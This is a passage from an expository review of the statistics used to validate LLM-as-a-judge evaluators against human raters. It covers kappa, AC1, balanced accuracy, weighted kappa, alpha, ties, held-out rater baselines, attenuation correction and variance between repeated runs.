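Statisticians call it the kappa paradox when agreement is high but kappa is low. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), raters scored a sample of models on several attributes. On one attribute they agreed on 13 of 14 models, but kappa was 0.00 because nearly every score was the same. On another they agreed on all 14, and the reported kappa was again 0.00, although strictly it is undefined when both raters use only one label. Almost every refusal label in a safety evaluation may be "no", so *LLM Judges Inconsistently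 Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports exact agreement next to the chance-corrected figures.

A low kappa can still be a fair measure of a judge. When 1% of replies are harmful, the judge that is right 90% of the time wrongly flags about eleven harmless replies for every harmful one it finds. Someone reading the flagged replies would reasonably consider it a poor judge.

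The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a coefficient, AC1, that has the same form as kappa but calculates expected agreement differently. For two labels, the expected agreement is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average of the rates at which the people and the judge choose "harmful". *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that this value can never exceed 0.5, whereas kappa's can approach 1. The table compares three judges on the same 100 replies and includes balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on harmful replies and its accuracy on harmless ones.

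| Judge | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Kappa | AC1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.643 | 0.942 | 0.75 |
| Strict | 0 | 9 | 0.91 | 0.643 | 0.880 | 0.95 |
| Always "harmless" | 10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.890 | 0.50 |

AC1 is high for all three, and slightly higher for the judge that never finds a harmful reply than for the one that finds them all, so it is a poor choice for validating a judge of rare behaviour. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) explains that expected agreement is not observed but comes from a model of how raters would label items without any real agreement, and that AC1 and kappa use different models. The paper cites simulations by Konstantinidis and colleagues in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. It also cites an objection by Vach and Gerke that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the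 quantity being estimated. The verbal bands usually used to interpret kappa do not carry over to AC1, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against applying them to it. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* lists the bands of Landis and Koch, who called a kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" but admitted that their limits were arbitrary.

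With real labels, AC1 can be high even when people hardly agree on which items deserve the less common label. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) had two people compare pairs of answers, one plain and one with citations added. In one set of 100 pairs, the plain answer was only slightly more specific. The two people agreed on 96 pairs, for an AC1 of 0.958, but both preferred the plain answer in only one pair. Treated as yes-or-no labels, these counts give a kappa of about 0.3. The two people evidently agreed that most pairs were about equal, but hardly agreed on which ones were not. Zhao and colleagues interpret the set as near the limit of what people can distinguish, which AC1 alone would not suggest.

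Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* for using balanced accuracy when developers use a judge to compare how often different systems misbehave. Suppose a judge flags a share s of the harmful replies and a share f of the harmless ones. If the true rate of harmful replies is x, the judge reports a rate of sx + f(1 − x). The reported difference between two systems is therefore the true difference multiplied by s − f. This factor is known as Youden's J and equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. Neither s nor f depends on how common harmful replies are. The argument assumes that s and f are the same for both systems, which is false if the judge favours one of them.

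In one of their cases, 8.3% of 1,000 labelled responses contained a safety violation. Judge A found 76% of the violations and raised false alarms on about 15% of the other responses. Judge B found 57% and raised false alarms on about 8%. A has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 against 0.75, but B has the higher accuracy, 0.90 against 0.85. Kappa, calculated from the counts, is also higher for B, at 0.42 against 0.38.

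Collot and colleagues conclude that A is the better judge. It does preserve more of a true difference between two systems, since a 10-point difference would appear as about 6.1 percentage points with A and 4.9 with B. But A's measured violation rate on these responses is 19.6% and B's is 11.6%, so B is much closer to the true 8.3%. A's additional false alarms also make its rates noisier. Dividing J by the standard deviation of each judge's verdicts gives 1.55 for A and 1.53 for B, so they would detect a small difference about equally well on a benchmark with a similar violation rate.

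In 75.2% of the team's 100,000 simulated scenarios, balanced accuracy picked the judge that ranked systems best. Accuracy did so in 67.5% and F1, which combines precision and recall, in 61.7%. However, the simulated judges' error rates were random, so many were far worse than any judge a developer would consider.

### Ordered categories

Ratings from 1 to 5 are categories with an order, and ordinary kappa ignores the order. It treats a judge's 4 as no closer to a human 5 than a 1 would be. Weighted kappa assigns a cost to each disagreement:

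weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed cost ÷ average cost expected by chance)

The penalty for a disagreement is the distance between the two scores under linear weights and the square of that distance under quadratic weights. The expected penalty is the average over all pairings of a human score with a judge score.

In the earlier example, people scored five items 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the judge scored them 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5. Ordinary kappa is 0.25, since only two scores match. The average distance is 0.8 and the expected distance is 1.44, so linear weighted kappa is 1 − 0.8 ÷ 1.44 = 0.444. The average squared distance is 1.2 and the expected squared distance is 3.2, so quadratic weighted kappa is 1 − 1.2 ÷ 3.2 = 0.625. This equals the concordance coefficient for these scores, as it always does when the variances in the concordance formula use the number of items as the divisor.

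The weights alone can move the result from 0.44 to 0.63, so a figure labelled only "weighted kappa" is ambiguous. Quadratic weights favour raters whose disagreements are all small. On one dimension in *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, every disagreement was by a single level, and the quadratic kappa was 0.912, higher than the ordinary kappa. A few large disagreements can instead make the quadratic kappa lower than the linear one. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, one set of counts had a linear kappa of 0.91 and a quadratic kappa of 0.85.

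Krippendorff's alpha compares observed and expected disagreement in a similar way:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Krippendorff's alpha can handle any number of raters and items that some raters skipped. It calculates expected disagreement from all the raters' labels pooled together. Nominal distance treats any two different labels as equally far apart, and alpha for the five items is then 0.289. Ordinal distance is the number of labels between two scores plus half the labels at each of those scores. Alpha uses the square of this distance, which gives 0.746 for the same items.

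In the example, the ten pooled labels contain one 1, one 2, three 3s and three 4s, so ordinal alpha treats the distance from 1 to 3 as equal to the distance from 3 to 4. It therefore penalizes the judge's two-point error on the worst item no more than a one-point error between 3 and 4, which partly explains why ordinal alpha is so much higher than quadratic kappa.

For yes-or-no labels from several judges, alpha is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two judges. Rao and Callison-Burch calculate that alpha is only 0.0013 higher than Fleiss' kappa when three judges label 100 items and Fleiss' kappa is 0.6.

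The choice of statistic can change how judges rank. Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared six judges with human raters on a scale from 1 to 4 for legal search. GPT-4o matched the human rating exactly on 56% of items, with a kappa of 0.35, an alpha of 0.70 and a Spearman correlation of 0.73. LLaMA-2-70B ranked second by Spearman correlation (0.68) but last by exact agreement (26%) and kappa (0.07). It apparently ordered the items reasonably well but gave them the wrong ratings. Pradhan and colleagues recommend AC2, the version of Gwet's coefficient for ordered labels, when ratings are skewed. GPT-4o's AC2 with quadratic weights was 0.78, the highest of the seven statistics they reported for that judge.

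### Ties between two answers

Many judges compare two answers and return "A", "B" or "tie". A tie can mean that the answers are equally good, that the judge failed to identify the better one, or that it gave inconsistent verdicts. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had GPT-4 judge each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and counted a win only if both verdicts favored the same answer. They counted inconsistent verdicts as ties.

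MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. On the first turn, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons when ties were excluded and 66% when they were included. Excluding ties removed over a third of the votes, reducing them from 1,343 to 859. It also raised the agreement expected by chance, since two random judges would agree half the time with two labels and a third of the time with three. Correcting for chance gives agreement of about 0.70 without ties and 0.49 with them.

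Removing ties can also hide differences between judges. On votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with people on 87% of comparisons without ties, and Claude on 84%. With ties included, the figures were 64% and 53%. Claude gave a consistent preference much less often than GPT-4, and the figures without ties excluded the comparisons where it didn't.

Ties probably also explain most of the gap between exact agreement and kappa on MT-Bench in *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which tested 21 judges, including leading models from spring 2026. Kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points below exact agreement for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.511, and its exact agreement was 0.849. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third. But with chance agreement of one third, exact agreement of 0.849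 would give a kappa of 0.77, not 0.51.

Their exact-agreement figure excludes comparisons that people called ties, whereas kappa appears to include them. With the same baseline, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to 67% agreement, almost the same as the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found with ties. On RewardBench, a benchmark whose human labels have no ties, the gap between exact agreement and kappa was much smaller, averaging about 10 points. When two labels are equally common, kappa is twice the accuracy minus 1, so the gap equals the judge's error rate, which averaged about 9% on RewardBench.

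The study's comparison of judges by kappa alone avoids this problem. It also shows that a judge's rank can change greatly between datasets. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct.

Machine translation researchers had already spent years changing how they counted ties. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) lists the versions of Kendall's tau that the annual WMT competition used. The 2010 version ignored pairs that were tied in the human scores and counted a tie in the metric's scores as an error. The 2013 version ignored all ties, and by 2021 the competition was using tau-b. None of these gave a metric credit for correctly predicting a tie. *Ties Matter* proposes a simple accuracy measure that does, the share of all pairs that the metric orders correctly or correctly leaves tied. It illustrates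 the difference with six translations that people score 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2.

| Metric's scores | Wrong pairs out of 15 | Tau-b | 2010 version | Accuracy with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The metric in the second row ranks four equally good translations one above another, yet it gets a perfect score under the 2010 rule. In real English-to-German data, where 53% of pairs had tied human scores, a metric that prompted GPT-4 ranked 1st of 18 by tau-b, 15th by the 2010 rule and 6th by the new accuracy.

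Tau-b also had a loophole, because it is undefined when a metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score, and WMT left such sentences out of the average. The metric MaTESe scored 0.281 on the 773 sentences that remained, ahead of Metric-X, which scored 0.270 on 1,133. On the same 773 sentences, Metric-X scored higher than MaTESe, at 0.296.

When a metric's scores are so fine-grained that it almost never produces ties, Deutsch and colleagues treat any difference below a threshold as a tie and choose the threshold that maximises accuracy. The best threshold did not transfer well between two Chinese-to-English datasets, one with 23% ties and the other with 41%. The new accuracy also shares ordinary accuracy's weakness when one label dominates. On the English-to-German data, labelling every pair a tie gave an accuracy of 0.534, compared with 0.605 for the best real metric.

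Whether a tie is correct depends on the pair. When two answers have the same content, a tie is the right verdict, but under a plain prompt GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations in 85.8% of one set of such pairs. Zhao and colleagues gave judges increasingly strict instructions to ignore citations, which worked on these pairs. But the stricter prompts also produced ties on pairs in which people clearly preferred the answer without citations because its reasoning was more complete. Accuracy on pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer stayed at 93% or higher, so a test restricted to obvious errors would have missed the problem. Removing the citations in a separate step before judging restored the right preference in at least 96.5% of cases.

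### Three ways to treat "cannot assess"

Some judges may also answer that they lack the information for a verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch work through an example in which people and a judge decide whether each of 100 items meets a criterion.

| | Judge: met | Judge: not met | Judge: cannot assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: met | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| People: not met | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| People: cannot assess | 5 | 5 | 10 |

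An analyst can drop every item that either side marked "cannot assess", recode that answer as one of the two verdicts, or keep it as a third label. Rao and Callison-Burch recode it as "not met". The table below adds the result of recoding it as "met".

| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Items | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 70 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Recoded as "not met" | 100 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
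| Recoded as "met" | 100 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Kept as a third label | 100 | 0.60 | 0.37 |

Each treatment estimates a different quantity. Dropping the answers measures agreement on items where both sides gave a definite answer. This represents the whole set only if abstaining is unrelated to an item's difficulty, which is rarely plausible. Recoding the answers measures agreement under a rule for missing evidence, such as failing any item that a judge can't assess. In a safety evaluation, recoding "cannot assess" as "harmless" would hide the replies that a person may need to check.

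Keeping the third label, "cannot assess", lets the analyst measure whether the judge also identifies the items that people find impossible to assess. The five coefficients that are equivalent for two labels then generally give different values. The analyst must also decide how serious each kind of disagreement is. Ordinary kappa treats "met" against "cannot assess" as being as bad as "met" against "not met", while a weighted version can count it as half as bad. Haldar and Hockenmaier make a similar choice for preferences by treating "A", "tie" and "B" as ordered, so that choosing the opposite answer counts as a larger disagreement than choosing a tie.

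If an analyst drops abstentions, a judge that declines the hard items can get a higher score. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore also ask for the share of items the judge answered, since a kappa of 0.7 from a judge that abstains on 40% of items is not comparable with the same kappa from one that abstains on 5%.

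## The human labels as a yardstick

All the statistics so far assume that the human labels are correct, although people misread items, get tired and apply different standards. A second panel would therefore score the same items somewhat differently, and even a perfect judge could not predict the part of the scores that changes between panels.

### The reliability of one rater and of a panel

Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for exams and questionnaires, treats every score as a true score plus an error. The true score is the average an item would get from a very large number of similar raters. If V is the variance of the true scores across items and E is the variance of one rater's errors, the reliability of a single rater is

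R₁ = V ÷ (V + E)

Nobody can observe the true scores. But if two raters' errors are unrelated, their ratings have only the true scores in common, so the correlation between the ratings estimates R₁.

Averaging the scores of k raters leaves V unchanged and divides E by k. The reliability of the average is therefore V ÷ (V + E/k), which is the same as

Rₖ = k × R₁ ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × R₁]

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. Narayanan estimates R₁ at 0.559 for the SummEval experts' ratings of coherence. The mean of the three experts' ratings then has a reliability of 3 × 0.559 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.559) = 0.792, so about a fifth of the variance in the averaged scores is noise.

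A judge that returned the true score of every summary would correlate with these averages at √0.792 = 0.890, the square root of the panel's reliability, which is the ceiling. The ceiling is higher than the reliability because only the panel's averages contain noise. A second panel of three similar experts would also have noise in its scores, so it would correlate with the first at only about 0.79.

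| Number of experts rating coherence | Reliability of their mean | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.559 | 0.748 |
| 3 | 0.792 | 0.890 |
| 5 | 0.864 | 0.929 |
| 10 | 0.927 | 0.963 |

Going from one expert to three raises the ceiling by 0.14, but adding seven more raises it by only another 0.07. The ceiling also depends on the question. With the same three experts, it is 0.845 for relevance and 0.982 for consistency.

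The formula assumes that raters err independently, which is doubtful here because the SummEval experts could see each other's scores in their second round. Their Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second. Some of that increase must come from corrected slips, but some may come from experts adopting a colleague's mistake. The formula counts shared mistakes as part of the true score, so the ceiling may be too high for a panel whose members had worked alone.

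### Correction for attenuation

Noise in the labels lowers, or attenuates, a correlation. The standard correction divides by the square roots of both reliabilities:

corrected r = observed r ÷ √(panel's reliability × judge's reliability)

The judge's reliability is 1 if repeated runs always give the same scores. Narayanan's judge, the open model Qwen2.5-32B, meets this condition because its score is an average of the digits 1 to 5, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns to them, with no random choice of words. The judge's observed correlation with the experts on coherence is 0.568, which becomes 0.568 ÷ 0.890 = 0.638 after correction. The corrected figure estimates how well the judge would agree with the average of an unlimited number of such experts.

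The correction assumes that the raters' errors are unrelated to the true scores, to each other and to the judge's errors. If the raters had consulted a language model similar to the judge, for example, they and the judge would make some of the same mistakes, and the correction would inflate a correlation that was already too high. The estimate of reliability can also be wrong. An observed r of 0.80 and an estimated reliability of 0.60 give a corrected value of 1.03, but a correlation cannot exceed 1.

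A study should therefore report the corrected figure beside the raw one, never in place of it. Suppose one study finds an r of 0.57 with a panel whose reliability is 0.90, and another finds 0.30 with a panel whose reliability is 0.25. Both corrected values are 0.60, but half of the second comes from the correction. The correction is larger when the labels are less reliable, so a study that published only corrected figures would hide how unreliable its labels were.

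### Comparing the judge with a panel and people with each other

Developers often want to know whether a judge does as well as a person, and many validation reports compare two correlations that differ in more than who did the rating. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, 16 managers each rated ten AI-written business decisions on four criteria, giving 40 scores per person. The judge's Spearman correlation with the managers' average was 0.715, while the average correlation between two managers was 0.158. The paper concludes that the judge agrees with the managers' overall opinion more consistently than any single manager agrees with another.

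Taken literally, this is wrong, since one pair of managers reached 0.88. The larger problem is that the judge was compared with the average of 16 people, which is far less noisy than the single colleague each manager was compared with. The formulas above are meant for Pearson correlations, but they give a rough estimate of the effect. If R₁ is 0.158, the average of 15 managers has a reliability of 0.74, and one manager should correlate with it at about √(0.158 × 0.74) = 0.34, which reduces the judge's lead from 0.56 to 0.37.

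So the judge still predicts the order of the group's scores better than a typical manager does. But the managers' averages on the four criteria were all between 4.45 and 4.66 out of 5, and such a narrow range lowers the correlations between managers.

A large panel of raters lets researchers measure the effect of averaging directly. Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, used recordings of English learners that about 80 trained raters had scored for fluency. Pairs of raters correlated at 0.393 on average, but individual raters correlated with the consensus at 0.62 on average, which is the "single-human ceiling" in the title. The median rater reached 0.73. Uehara's automatic scorer, which combines measures of speech timing with a language model's judgment, reached 0.818, though about a fifth of the raters agreed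 with the consensus better than the scorer did.

The remedy is to hold out one rater at a time, average the others, and correlate both the held-out rater and the judge with that average. After repeating this for every rater, the analyst compares the two sets of correlations. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* to compare 36 human raters with a GPT-5 judge that rated how well an advertisement fits the surrounding text. The judge had a higher correlation with the rest of the group than 29 of the 36 raters did.

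Narayanan's figures for the SummEval experts show how the choice of comparison can change the conclusion.

| Dimension | Two experts drawn at random | Judge against all three experts | One expert against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.559 | 0.568 | 0.722 |
| Consistency | 0.900 | 0.605 | 0.934 |
| Fluency | 0.727 | 0.433 | 0.794 |
| Relevance | 0.453 | 0.594 | 0.595 |

The judge and the experts are level on relevance when one expert is held out and compared with the average of the other two, although the judge seems to be ahead without this step. On coherence, holding out an expert turns the judge's tiny lead into a clear deficit. The comparison still slightly favours the judge, because it is scored against the average of all three experts.

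The formulas would predict a correlation of only 0.63 for a held-out expert on coherence, lower than the observed 0.722. The most likely reason is that some experts are stricter than others. Drawing experts at random mixes strict and lenient scores, which lowers the correlation, but a constant difference between two particular experts doesn't affect it. If this explanation is right, the reliability of these three experts' average score is also higher than 0.792, and the ceiling for coherence is somewhat above 0.890.

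A held-out person is easy to beat when people's ratings are noisy. One rater's correlation with the true scores is √R₁, so a judge does better than the average rater whenever its own correlation with the true scores is above √R₁. For the managers, R₁ is 0.158, so the threshold is about 0.40. A judge could exceed that by being consistent, even if it missed much of what the managers cared about.

### Items on which people disagree

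A single figure for a whole dataset mixes easy items with disputed ones. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) separates them. In MNLI, one of the datasets it uses, five people labelled each item by whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table compares Krippendorff's alpha among the human labellers with alpha between their majority label and a Claude 3 Sonnet judge.

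| Human labels | Share of items | People with each other | Judge with the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five the same | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five the same | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Less agreement | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Over all items the judge seems as good as a person, but only because of the disputed items. On the undisputed ones it falls well short. Elangovan and colleagues found the same pattern in SummEval. On coherence, for instance, a Mistral judge had an alpha of 0.55 with the experts' median on the most disputed summaries, while the experts had an alpha of only 0.19 with each other.

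Elangovan and colleagues also showed in a simulation that even random labels can appear to beat people on disputed items. If two people give opposite yes-or-no labels to every item in a group, they never agree with each other, but labels chosen by coin toss agree with each of them about half the time. The researchers therefore recommend reporting results separately for each level of human agreement.

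He, Shan and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* that such a breakdown still needs a fair human baseline. They reanalysed three software engineering benchmarks in which people had rated code summaries, code readability, and commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to changes. Their results suggest that pooling the labels and selecting items by disagreement can each give the judge an apparent advantage.

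The effect of pooling is clearest in the commit messages, which six people rated for how well they explained the reason for a change. On the most disputed half of the messages, GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.63 with the median human rating, while the raters had an alpha of 0.40 with each other. A held-out rater had an alpha of 0.57 with the median of the other five. Using that figure as the human baseline cut GPT-4's lead from 0.24 to 0.06, and the smaller lead was not statistically significant.

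The effect of selection is harder to remove. An item counts as disputed because these particular raters' scores happened to be far apart, so their agreement on it is low by construction. The judge's scores played no part in the selection, so they don't have this disadvantage. He and colleagues used two controls for this.

The split-panel control divides the six raters into two groups of three. One group's ratings determine which items are disputed, and the other group supplies both the labels and the human baseline. GPT-4's lead on the disputed commit messages, averaged over all 20 splits, was 0.03. A further check used five raters' ratings both to select the items and as the labels for scoring GPT-4 and the sixth rater. GPT-4 trailed the sixth rater by 0.04, with an interval from 0.03 ahead to 0.12 behind.

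The other control puts a person in the judge's place. Each code summary had three human ratings, so one is treated as the judge's and the summary counts as disputed if the other two differ. In the ordinary analysis, GPT-4-turbo led people by 0.43 on disputed summaries when judging whether the content was adequate. In the control, the human "judge" led by 0.48 for Java code and 0.39 for Python, while GPT-4-turbo, treated the same way, led by 0.26 and 0.30. Such a lead is therefore not evidence of superhuman judgment, since an ordinary rater can achieve it too.

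Selecting unanimous items also exaggerates the judge's deficit on undisputed items. The people's alpha in the MNLI table is 1.00 by definition, since the row contains only unanimous items. When He and colleagues instead selected commit messages on which the other five raters agreed unanimously, the held-out person's alpha was 0.76 for explaining the reason and 0.93 for describing the change. GPT-4 was still significantly below both, so part of the deficit is real.

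Over all items, people agreed with each other more than the original judges agreed with them in all nine comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in eight. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did not consistently improve on the original judges. One exception to the human lead was on code readability, where a system in which several agents negotiate a score had an alpha of 0.52 with the panel, against 0.40 for a held-out person. The system's lead became significant under the stricter check, so a judge can also come out ahead under the fair baseline.

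Comparing individuals with individuals avoids the pooling problem. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated classification tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts for each. The three researchers labelled the texts themselves, without discussing difficult cases, and 13 language models labelled them using the same written rules. Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with each researcher about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

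The models also disagreed most on the texts that people disagreed on, and clearer rules raised agreement both among people and between people and models. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and rules, and that a mismatch with a human label is not necessarily the model's error. A group of disputed items may therefore be a reason to rewrite the instructions before collecting more labels.

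### The alternative annotator test

After a held-out comparison, a developer must still decide how close is close enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the comparison into a test with a yes-or-no result. The test needs at least three human annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items.

1. Remove one person from the panel.
2. For each item, measure how closely the judge matches the remaining people, and how closely the removed person does. For categories, the measure is the share of the remaining people who gave the same label. For numbers, it is the typical size of the difference.
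3. Find the share of items on which the judge is at least as close as the person, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the judge. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly greater than the person's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects how much cheaper the judge is.
5. Repeat this for every person, and correct the p-values for the number of tests.
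6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose that, out of 100 items, the judge is closer on 20, the person is closer on 25, and they tie on 55. Counting ties for both, the shares are 0.75 for the judge and 0.80 for the person. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge needs to beat 0.60 and wins, with a p-value of about 0.01 before correction. With an allowance of 0.1, it needs to beat 0.70 and fails, with a p-value of about 0.23.

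Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 when the human annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are trained annotators and 0.1 when they are crowdworkers. They tested different allowances on four models, two versions of Gemini 1.5 and two of GPT-4o. Nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3, and nearly every one failed when it was below 0.05. A reported pass is therefore hard to interpret unless the allowance is reported too. A pass at 0.2 does not show that the judge equals an expert, because a judge can pass even if the expert is closer to the panel more often than the judge is.

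The test can also reward a judge for matching a skewed distribution of labels. Calderon and colleagues recommend comparing judges by their average advantage probability, which is the judge's share from step 3 averaged over the people. On SummEval, the small model Mistral-7B had the highest value, 0.62, although its correlation with the human scores was only 0.12. GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.54 but an advantage probability of 0.48. The experts gave a 5 for consistency 89% of the time, and Mistral-7B was the only model that gave 5 nearly as often. Calderon and colleagues advise testing each dimension separately and propose a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight.

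### The human-likeness score in *Judge's Verdict*

*Judge's Verdict* asks a different question, whether a judge's agreement with people falls within the range of their agreement with each other. Three people and 54 judges scored 1,994 answers for accuracy. For each judge that passed the correlation filter, the researchers computed Cohen's kappa with each person, averaged the three values, and calculated

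z = (judge's average kappa − average kappa between people) ÷ standard deviation of the kappas between people

They call a judge "human-like" if z is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if z is above 1. Of the 36 judges that passed the filter, 23 were human-like and four were super-consistent.

The test is fair in one respect, since it compares individuals with individuals. But three people form only three pairs, so the standard deviation in the formula is calculated from three numbers, and a panel with one erratic member makes the test easier to pass. A judge with an average kappa of 0.77 would have a z of −1.8 and fail if the kappas between people were 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82, but would have a z of −0.4 and pass if they were 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90.

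The published scores also do not quite fit the formula. The paper gives the average kappa between people as 0.801, yet a judge with a lower kappa of 0.790 has a z of +0.31. According to the paper, the human average varies with the judge in the group, but its formula for that average includes only pairs of people.

*Judge's Verdict* says super-consistency may mean that the judge identifies correct answers more reliably than individuals do, or that it ignores subtleties that cause people to disagree for good reasons. The agreement figures don't show which explanation is right, because a judge that always gave the panel's most common answer would tend to agree with each person more than the people agree with each other, even if that answer was wrong.

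### Reliable labels can measure the wrong thing

A measurement is reliable if repeating it would give much the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to. Nakamura and colleagues give the example of labelling texts by counting a keyword. Anyone can repeat the count exactly, but it usually captures the intended concept poorly.

Narayanan's comparison of SummEval's two panels shows how much the two properties can differ. Depending on the dimension, the Qwen2.5-32B judge's correlation is 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers. Noise in the crowdworkers' labels can't explain this gap. The mean of the five crowdworkers' labels has a reliability of about 0.83 on every dimension, higher than the experts' 0.79 on coherence, and a held-out crowdworker correlates with the other four at 0.61 to 0.63. Correcting for attenuation raises the judge's correlation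 with the crowdworkers on coherence only from 0.030 to 0.033.

A weak judge alone does not explain the low correlation with the crowdworkers' scores. The experts' average scores predict them no better than the judge does, with correlations of 0.01 to 0.07. As the Qwen model grew from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, its average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.053.

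Narayanan then measured how much of the variance in each panel's scores depends on which system wrote the summary. The share is 18% to 34% for the experts and about 1% for the crowdworkers, whose share is no more than expected by chance. The source article accounts for 11% to 16% of the variance in the crowdworkers' scores, compared with about 6% expected by chance. The crowdworkers' labels are therefore almost useless for ranking summarisation systems, however reliable they are.

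We don't know what the crowdworkers were responding to. Summary length has almost no relation to their scores. Fabbri and colleagues noticed that crowdworkers tended to give a summary similar scores on all four dimensions, but the crowdworkers' overall scores don't match the experts' overall scores either. A clerical error that attached the crowd ratings to the wrong summaries of the right articles would also fit the pattern, because the workers would still agree with each other and the differences between systems would disappear. There is no direct evidence of such an error, but a reliability coefficient could not detect it.

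The finding comes from one dataset, one family of judge models and one prompt template. Only the experts had a second round, so the gap can't be attributed to expertise alone, and Narayanan does not claim that either panel is right. The comparison is hard to repeat elsewhere because it requires two identifiable panels that rated the same items, with every rating published. Of the 13 datasets Narayanan examined, only SummEval allowed it for individual items.

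## Averaging repeated runs of the judge

A developer can cheaply reduce the noise in a judge's scores by running the judge several times and averaging the results. Reducing the noise in human labels is more expensive because it takes more people. Averaging helps more when the judge's scores vary more between runs, but it does not remove errors that recur in every run.

### Why the same judge gives different scores

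A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At temperature 1 the model uses the probabilities as they are, lower temperatures favour the more likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely one. A judge that gives a summary a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 3 with probability 0.4 will often change its score between runs at temperature 1 but, in theory, never at temperature 0. If the judge writes its reasoning before the score, an early random choice can also change the reasoning that follows.

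Even temperature 0 does not guarantee identical replies. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server that processes many requests together may change that order depending on how many arrive at once. These small differences can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, repeatedly asked two small OpenAI models which of two answers was better, and suspects that this caused some of the changes in their verdicts. At temperature 1, an average of 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from the judge's most common verdict on the same question. At temperature 0, the figures were still 2.8% and 7.9%.

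The company hosting the model may also affect the results. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) used cheap open models to grade proofs through a service that sent each request to one of a changing set of hosts. For the less stable judges, the share of pass-or-fail verdicts that matched the human ones typically changed by about two percentage points between runs. Grayzel attributes part of this change to ordinary sampling and possibly part to the changing hosts.

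Repeated runs can also make a judge look more consistent than it is. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) first tried to measure the noise between runs and found that 99.8% of the repeats were identical, because an intermediate service had stored the first reply and returned it again. Anand discovered this from the identifiers attached to the replies. A lack of any variation at a temperature above 0 is a reason to check for stored replies.

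### From 20 samples to an expected score

The practice of averaging many runs owes much to Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, who had language models rate summaries from 1 to 5. The models usually returned whole numbers, even when the prompt asked for decimals, and on some tasks gave most items the same score. Liu and colleagues therefore calculated an expected score, which weights each possible score s by the probability p(s) that the judge gives it:

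expected score = Σ p(s) × s

If the judge gives a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 3 with probability 0.4, the expected score is 3.6. GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time, so the researchers drew 20 scores per summary at temperature 1 and used the share of each score as its probability. This is the same as taking the mean of the 20 scores, so twelve 4s and eight 3s also give 3.6.

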